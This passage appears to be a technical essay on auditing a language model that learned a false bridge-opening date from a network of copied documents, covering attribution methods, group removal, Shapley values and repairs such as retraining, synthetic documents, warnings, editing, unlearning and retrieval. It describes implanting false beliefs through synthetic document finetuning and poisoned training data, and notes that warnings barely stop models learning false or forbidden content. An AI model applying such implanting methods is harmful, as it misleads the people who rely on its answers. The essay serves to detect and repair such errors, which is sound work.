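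Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with fifty documents per fact, a simple gradient method then recovered 100% of the right documents, up from 1%. On a separate set of real facts, they ranked documents with the factor removed, deleted the top-ranked ones and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 40%, compared with 8% when the original TRAK method ranked the documents. However, the tests were limited to finetuning and single-token answers. Keyword search also did well on the invented facts, because each contained distinctive words.

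Other work from 2026 reduces the storage or computation that gradient methods need. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the stored gradients further. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it cut storage from about 1,640 to 81 gibibytes with a small loss of quality, and the time to trace 1,000 answers from 782 to 36 seconds. Its largest test covered a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million post-training examples, but the corpus that OLMoTrace searches has about 800 times as many documents. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) adjusts the model in two opposite directions and compares the resulting losses on the training documents, which avoids computing a gradient for every document.

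### Why one document at a time fails

Even a perfect measurement of each document's influence could miss the bridge network. Suppose the model answers 1871 whenever at least 15 documents give that date. If the auditor removes any one of the 40 documents, 39 remain and the answer stays the same, so every document scores zero. The scores also sum to zero, although removing all 40 documents would change the answer.

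The result changes if the auditor removes documents by origin. The model stops answering 1871 when the 31 documents that go back to the leaflet are removed. It still answers 1871 when the nine that go back to the database entry are removed, leaving only the leaflet's 31. In this example, the leaflet's documents are necessary and sufficient for the false answer as a group, even though removing any one of them doesn't change it.

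*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves a general version of the first result. If two or more items in a dataset do the same job, removing any one of them alone has no effect, so each scores zero. The documents in a misinformation network do much the same job by definition.

Real models don't switch answers at a fixed number of documents, but the problem also arises without a sharp threshold. In the crude frequency benchmark, the answer 1871 starts with a probability of 40/50, and removing one false document lowers this by about 0.004. Adding up that effect for the leaflet's 31 documents predicts that removing them all would lower the probability by 0.12, but it actually falls by 0.33, to 9/19.

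Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct for this by adding a term for each pair of documents in the group. The term is large when both documents push the answer the same way. In the benchmark, a similar second-order correction would raise the predicted fall from 0.12 to 0.20, which is closer but still too low. Heo and colleagues found that their estimates matched retraining results better than simple sums did, but they tested this on small classifiers, not on language models.

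Other methods remove many documents at once but still give each one a separate score. *STRIDE* (2026) calculates the scores from the effects of removing many different subsets, assuming that only a small fraction of the training data matters. Forty documents in a huge corpus would fit that assumption, but a sum of separate scores can't represent a threshold. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows that picking the documents with the highest scores can miss the most influential group, and that recalculating the scores after each removal works better. In the threshold example, though, the scores would stay at zero until the auditor had removed 25 documents.

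### Removal by group and the Shapley value

Removing a whole group answers the auditor's practical question directly, but the result can mislead if two groups support the same claim. If five documents were enough for the model to answer 1871, either the leaflet's group of 31 or the database entry's group of nine would be enough on its own. Removing either group alone would leave the answer unchanged, so both would seem harmless.

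The Shapley value, from game theory, deals with this by averaging a document's contribution over all orders in which the documents could enter the corpus. With a threshold of 15, a document changes the answer only if it arrives fifteenth. Each of the forty documents is equally likely to arrive fifteenth, so each has a value of 1/40. The leaflet's documents together get 31/40 of the credit, and the database entry's get 9/40.

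The auditor can also treat each group as a single unit, as *Shapley values for cluster importance* (2020) proposes. The groups can then be added in only two orders. With a threshold of 15, the leaflet's group changes the answer in both, so it gets all the credit. This differs from the 31/40 above because that calculation includes cases where only some of the leaflet's copies are present. An auditor who plans to keep or remove each group as a whole should use the group calculation.

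| Documents needed for the answer 1871 | Remove the leaflet's 31 | Remove the database entry's 9 | Shapley values (leaflet, database) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No change | No change | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 |
| 15 | Answer changes | No change | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 35 | Answer changes | Answer changes | 0.5, 0.5 | +1 |

The Shapley values are the same in the first and last rows, although either group is enough to produce the false answer in the first row and both are necessary in the last. Removing only the leaflet's documents would therefore correct the answer in the last case but not in the first. The interaction is the effect of both groups together minus the sum of their separate effects. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes a more general version of this measure, in which a negative value means that the groups duplicate each other and a positive value means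 that they reinforce each other.

Shapley values for single documents also make the documents in a large network look harmless. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) found in a small example that items in larger clusters received lower values. Each of the forty bridge documents gets 0.025, whereas a page that caused an error by itself would get 1. An auditor who ranked single documents would reach that page first.

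The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Exact values for forty separate documents would require training a model on every possible subset, or about 1.1 trillion models. Two groups require only four models: one trained with both, one with neither and one with each alone. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes estimates that take less computation because they sample random orderings of the documents instead of using all of them, but these still require many models. Even limited retraining takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports about 5,700 hours of graphics-processor time for checking its attributions by retraining. *GUDA* (2026), which deals with image generators, tries to make a trained model forget a group instead of training a new model without it, so the reliability of the result depends on how well the forgetting works.

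Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, reduced the computation needed by repeating only part of the training. They took saved versions of OLMo 2 from shortly before the model learned certain facts, replaced the relevant documents in the next batch of data and resumed training. Identical runs gave slightly different results, so they repeated each one five times.

Nadkarni and colleagues' results also show how hard it is to identify the right group of documents. Replacing every document in the batch that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", reduced learning but did not stop it. Accuracy remained 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always choosing the most common answer. Learning stopped only when they replaced every document that mentioned either part, which made up 17 to 44% of the batch. They suggest that earlier batches or indirect connections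 between documents could explain the difference.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) found a similar result in Persian. Removing the sentences that contained both parts of a fact left a recall score of 30.1%. Removing every sentence that mentioned the subject lowered it to 24.4%, about the same as the English base model's 24.1%. In the bridge corpus, an auditor who removed only sentences with both the bridge's name and "1871" would leave in the notices that put its centenary in 1971.

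### When the corpus is closed

Most of these methods need access that outsiders don't have. Text matching requires the training data, gradient methods require the weights, and partial retraining also requires saved versions of the model and the exact order of its data. If a company publishes a model's weights but not its training data, an outsider can calculate influence scores for the forty documents, but the scores would not show whether the model was trained on them.

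An outsider with access only to a chatbot can still question it with search off, compare older and newer models, and check the answers for the leaflet's misspelling. Together, these tests could show that the model probably learned from the leaflet or its copies. Finding the copies in a public web crawl would show only that the company could have used them. The outsider could also train two versions of an open model, one with the forty documents and one without. If only the version trained with them answered 1871, that would show that the documents can cause the error, but the closed model could still have learned it elsewhere.

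The developer could settle much of this without publishing the corpus. Liu and colleagues note that any company with access to a model's full training data can run OLMoTrace on it. An outsider could therefore send the developer the forty documents and ask how many are in the corpus and how many times each appears. Finding out whether the leaflet's 31 documents caused the answer would take much more work, because the developer would have to retrain at least part of the model without them.

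## Removing the false claim and checking the repair

Suppose the auditor has shown that the leaflet's 31 documents taught the model the false date 1871. Deleting the documents now would not change that model. The developer can keep the error out of the next model, alter the current model's weights, or leave the weights alone and supply the right date whenever someone asks.

| Repair | What it changes | Main cost | How failure shows |
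|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the documents and retrain | The corpus, and with it all the weights | A full training run | Copies that the search missed bring 1871 back |
| Add true documents | The balance of the corpus, or the weights through further training | Producing the documents and training on them | The model mentions the bridge in unrelated answers or loses other facts |
| Mark documents as false | The text around the claim | Identifying the documents | The model learns 1871 anyway |
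| Train with source labels | What the model associates with each document | Small for website names, large for repeated document identifiers | Errors from trusted sources carry more weight |
| Edit the stored date | Selected weights | Little computation, but a separate edit for each fact | The centenary stays in 1971 |
| Unlearn the claim | The weights that produce 1871 | Further training | The model guesses another year, or 1871 returns |
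| Correct by retrieval | Only the text the model sees with the question | A reliable reference and a search for each question | 1871 returns when the search finds nothing |

### Deleting documents and retraining

Retraining from scratch is the most thorough repair, and Graf and colleagues warn that poisoned pretraining data may require it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the pretraining of a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens at roughly 1,500 GPU hours. Computation grows roughly in proportion to both parameters and tokens, so a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 4,100 times as much, or some six million hours. No developer would do that just to correct a false claim about a minor bridge. If the developer plans to train a new model anyway, the only extra work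 is finding and reviewing the documents to delete.

The search has to be nearly complete, though. If it misses ten of the forty false documents, the corpus still has ten documents for each date, and the crude frequency benchmark gives 1871 a probability of 0.5. The search also has to cover the anniversary notices and any other documents that imply the false date without stating it.

### Adding true documents

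The developer can also add true text. By the same benchmark, 1884 becomes more probable than 1871 once 31 more documents give the right date, but lowering the probability of 1871 to 0.1 would take 350 more. That many documents are unlikely to exist for a minor bridge, so the developer would have to generate them.

Synthetic document finetuning can do this for a model that has already finished training. Researchers have mostly used the method to implant falsehoods, but it doesn't require the claim to be false. Slocum and colleagues estimate that generating 40,000 documents for one claim costs about $80 with one commercial model and $16 with a cheaper one. Correcting the 1,000 bad claim groups in the invented corpus from the search example would cost about $16,000 to $80,000, plus the cost of training. The documents would need to cover the biography and the centenary as well as the date, or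 the model might learn the corrected year but not use it elsewhere.

Training on so much text about one subject can affect unrelated answers. A model in the same study, trained on documents about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, brought up the drug when the researchers asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages made such mentions rarer but did not eliminate them. Zucchet's team had also found that finetuning on new facts can quickly corrupt old ones.

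The developer should keep the corrective documents off the public web. Otherwise a later crawl could collect thousands of pages that agree on 1884 but all come from one company. The date would be right, but an auditor who counted those pages as independent confirmation would repeat the mistake made with the leaflet.

### Warnings on false documents

Sometimes a developer has good reason to keep a false document in the corpus. A model that has never read about bixonimania can't explain that it was a hoax. Experiments have found that keeping the document and adding a warning works poorly.

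Slocum and colleagues began every synthetic document with a one-sentence warning that someone had inserted the document into training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified which parts were false. Both warnings weakened belief in blatant errors but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible claims. The model could interpret the warnings, since it easily identified such documents as false when the researchers asked whether they were trustworthy.

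Before finetuning, Llama 3.3 70B rated the synthetic documents on most subjects as highly artificial, often nearly as artificial as documents with an explicit warning, but training on them still changed its answers. Teaching the model about synthetic document finetuning beforehand, with 40,000 paraphrases of an article on the method, made no difference either.

Each finetuned model rated the documents on the subject it was trained on as more realistic than the original model did. For some plausible claims, the finetuned models rated these documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages. An auditor who uses a model to help screen a corpus should therefore choose one that has not been trained on the suspected network.

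In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) tested stronger warnings on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The warnings appeared before and after each document and stated emphatically that its contents were untrue. One set of documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Others described a dentist, 24 novelists and 50 more people and things, all invented. The table shows how often the models' answers treated the claims as false.

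| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without warnings | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents with warnings | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Documents without warnings, with Penman's training module | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

The warnings made almost no difference except in the dentist case, where the models did worse with them. The 30% in that column is uncertain by 20 percentage points in either direction, so it is weak evidence that warnings backfire. Penman credits Mayne and colleagues with establishing the general effect, which they called "negation neglect", earlier in 2026. They also found that a model trained on examples of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden adopted the behaviour almost as often as one trained on the same examples without labels.

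A plausible explanation is that training rewards the model for predicting the words of the document, including "1871", whether or not a warning precedes them. The model could learn either that a false document gives the date as 1871 or that the bridge opened in 1871, and both would help it predict the text. The document never shows the model answering a later question with "that date is wrong". Penman suggests that the warning may also have too little effect because it is so short compared with the document.

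Penman's module changes the training instead of the text. Its small networks adjust the gradients, the directions in which training pushes the weights, whenever the model reads a marked document. To build the module, Penman had the model answer questions about thousands of invented subjects, with an instruction identifying them as fictional. Penman then trained the module until models trained on the documents with it gave similar answers without the instruction. This took about 190 hours of graphics-processor time, and Penman could then apply the module to new documents.

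The module did little harm to other knowledge. Answers about real facts surrounding the invented subjects drifted by 0.007 on Penman's scale, compared with 0.003 after the same training without the module. But Penman tested it only in finetuning, on one fairly small model, and the module stopped working when the learning rate was lower than the one used to build it. A developer would also have to identify the false documents first. Marking the whole leaflet as fiction would be crude, since most of it may be true.

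Slocum and colleagues found one kind of text that prevented a model from learning a false account. They trained the model on chats that began with an instruction to pretend the account was true. The model stopped giving the false answers when they removed the instruction. They suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents only partly prevented the learning.

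### Source labels

A label can identify a document's source without rating the document. Gao and colleagues put the website's name, such as "en.wikipedia.org", before each document for the first 90% of pretraining. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without labels. Their model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% for a model trained without labels. The unlabelled model needed 50% more text to reach the same score.

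Replacing every website name with a random string gave the same 56.7%. The benefit therefore came from grouping documents by website, and the model did not need to recognise a reputable name. Labels might also help against misinformation networks. A developer could give all 31 documents from the leaflet the same label, so that the model could learn that they share a source. Gao and colleagues measured general performance and did not test whether labels protect against a planted falsehood. The closest result is a rise from 35.2% to 38.5% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but each figure comes from a single training run.

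Later work has mostly examined which labels help and when. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared web addresses with quality scores and topic labels, and found that addresses made a model's predictions improve faster during training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that the website's name and the rest of the address each contributed something the other didn't. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse than other models at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt, but about as good when the prompt was longer. Labels could therefore be least helpful for short questions, such as one about a bridge's opening date.

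In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave each of 100,000 documents about invented people its own identifier and taught a model with 1.1 billion parameters to cite it. They then tested the model on questions about documents that had not appeared in its citation examples. When the identifier followed every sentence of a document, the model's first choice was the right document for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. Repeating the identifiers lengthened the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

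A citation would give someone who reads "1871" a document to check. But each fact in this experiment appeared in only one document, so the result doesn't show what a model would do with a fact that appears in forty. It might cite the biography, which looks respectable and has the same error as the leaflet.

To reduce the work involved, Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only sources that developers know to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. This could entrench those sources' errors. Wikipedia once contained the invented nickname "Brazilian aardvark", and a peer-reviewed journal cited the bixonimania preprint. Krasheninnikov's team had already found that a model could rely on a usually accurate source even when other documents contradicted it.

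Labels can also affect answers after training. When Gao and colleagues put the name of a trivia website before common-sense questions, their model answered 60.9% correctly, compared with 53.6% when they used the name of an anonymous message board. Making an assistant answer as if it were writing for a trusted website may improve its answers overall but also make it repeat more of that website's mistakes. People should therefore use labels to trace claims, but still run the checks on every source.

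### Editing the date and its ripple effects

Editing methods try to change one stored fact without retraining the whole model. AlphaEdit, which Slocum and colleagues tested, treats part of the model as a lookup table. The key is the activations at the last token of the subject (here, the bridge's name), and the method adjusts the weights so that this key leads to a new value (here, 1884). The key also carries information about the words before that token, so a long or complicated sentence can link the new value to the wrong thing.

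Even a perfect edit of the opening date may leave the rest of the false history in place:

- The engineer was 31 at the opening, when he should have been 44.
- The centenary was in 1971, when it should have been in 1984.
- Carts crossed the bridge during the flood of 1878, six years before it opened.

Ripple effects are the changes that should follow in other facts when one fact changes. Cohen, Biran and colleagues studied them in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). According to Slocum and colleagues, tests from that period mainly covered direct recall and simple logical consequences.

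In the researchers' own, more demanding tests, AlphaEdit failed to make models use the implanted claims reliably in related tasks, and the models did not keep to the claims when challenged. It often implanted one aspect of a claim but not the others, even though the researchers had also given it the connected facts by turning every clause of a several-paragraph description into a separate edit. Adding more differently worded edits for each fact did not consistently improve the results.

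They were implanting complicated falsehoods, though, and the method is much better suited to changing a single date. AlphaEdit might well correct the direct answer about the bridge. The developer could add edits for the engineer's age and the centenary, but nobody can list every fact that depends on the date. The edits must also leave some nearby facts unchanged. If the town's railway station really opened in 1871, an edit that changed its date to 1884 would create a new error.

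### Unlearning

Unlearning usually means further training that makes a chosen piece of knowledge less likely to appear in a model's answers. For the bridge, this would lower the probability of "1871" without teaching the model the right year.

Suppose the model gives 1871 a probability of 0.97, the correct year, 1884, a probability of 0.01, and all other years 0.02 together. If unlearning removes 1871 completely and the remaining probabilities grow in proportion, 1884 rises to only 0.01/0.03, or about 0.33. Two thirds of the answers would still be wrong, but they would vary from one attempt to the next, so semantic entropy could at least flag them. To get the right answer, the developer would have to combine unlearning with true documents.

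There is no true disease to replace bixonimania with. A good answer from the model would be that it doesn't know the disease, or that the disease was a hoax. Unlearning could produce the first answer, but the second requires the model to keep some knowledge of the claim.

Unlearning may also suppress a claim without removing it, so the auditor should check for 1871 in other languages and in longer tasks, not only in answers to the question the developer used in training.

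### Correcting at answer time

Retrieval is the fastest repair, because the developer only has to ensure that a search returns a reliable record with the date 1884. The developer can also correct that record later if it turns out to be wrong. Retrieval doesn't damage the weights, but it leaves the false date in them.

The model may also resist the correction. In the belief-depth tests by Slocum and colleagues, models often abandoned a false claim given in their prompt when challenged. If the prompt gives the bridge's correct date, 1884, but the model learned 1871 in training, a challenge could push it back to 1871. This is an inference, since the researchers didn't test true corrections against beliefs learned from a natural network.

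A developer could train the model to accept whatever appears in a marked part of the prompt. The model would then accept retrieved corrections, but it would also accept a retrieved copy of the leaflet. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* measured the effect of such training by counting words for "false" among the ten words the model most favoured internally. In the original model, false statements produced far more of these words than true ones. After training, false statements in the marked part produced an average of 0.013, hardly more than the 0.010 for true statements.

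The wording of a correction also matters. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked recent models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models gave the same answer as they had without the "not", such as "Madrid", in 37 to 71% of cases. Telling a model that the bridge did not open in 1871 is different from asking it a negated question, but the result is a good reason to state the correct year as well.

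### Checking the repair

The auditor should run the same tests, under the same conditions, before and after the repair. Without the earlier results, the auditor can't tell whether a wrong answer about another bridge is new. The developer should not see all the questions in advance. If the repair directly set the engineer's age to 44, for example, a correct answer about his age no longer shows that the model can work it out from the date.

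The table shows typical results for three outcomes, with the bridge questions from the earlier test. The last row assumes 500 questions about when other bridges opened.

| Check | Before | Repaired | Hidden | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening date | 1871 | 1884 | 1884 | 1884 |
| Could carts cross during the flood of 1878? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Engineer's age at the opening | 31 | 44 | 31 | 44 |
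| After a challenge to the date | Keeps 1871 | Keeps 1884 | Returns to 1871 | Keeps 1884 |
| Other bridges, correct answers | 430 | About 430 | About 430 | 400 |

A repair succeeds only if the model passes all of these checks. If the model answers the direct question with 1884 but 1871 still affects other answers, the repair has only hidden the error. An ordinary user might never see the wrong date but could still get a wrong answer about the flood. The error is also only hidden if the model answers 1884 with search on and 1871 with search off. One wrong answer is not enough to show that the false date remains, because the model may have made an arithmetic mistake, so the auditor should ask several connected questions and repeat each of them.

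If the repaired model still writes "1871" when it continues the old leaflet, it does not necessarily have a hidden belief in that date. Using 1871 in a new newspaper article about the bridge would be stronger evidence of one.

Damage is any change the repair makes to something it should have left alone. The total score can hide some of it. Suppose correct answers about other bridges fall from 430 to 400 because 40 right answers became wrong and 10 wrong ones became right. If the repair had no effect on these questions, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split of 40 to 10 or worse would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. A split of 12 to 10 would be very weak evidence of damage.

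Further training on any text may cause some of the damage. The developer can test this by training another copy of the model on the same amount of unrelated text, similar to how Penman separated the effect of the module from ordinary drift. If both copies lose the same facts, the corrective documents probably didn't cause the loss, but the repaired model will still give users wrong answers.

The auditor should also check for damage that questions about other bridges won't reveal. The model may now bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations, or it may accept invented rivers and towns as real more readily, as models did in the earlier experiments on implanted facts.

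If the model answers "I don't know" and also stops using 1871 in the connected questions, the repair has removed the false claim without supplying the true one. That may be acceptable for a minor bridge, and for a drug dose it is safer than a wrong figure. But if the model now gives the same answer about bridges whose dates it used to know, the repair has damaged the model.

The auditor should repeat the check after any later training. Penman reports that the effects of earlier methods for teaching a model to treat a claim as fictional wore off when further finetuning pushed the model back towards the claim. A bridge repair could fail in the same way if the next update trains the model on a fresh crawl that still contains the leaflet.
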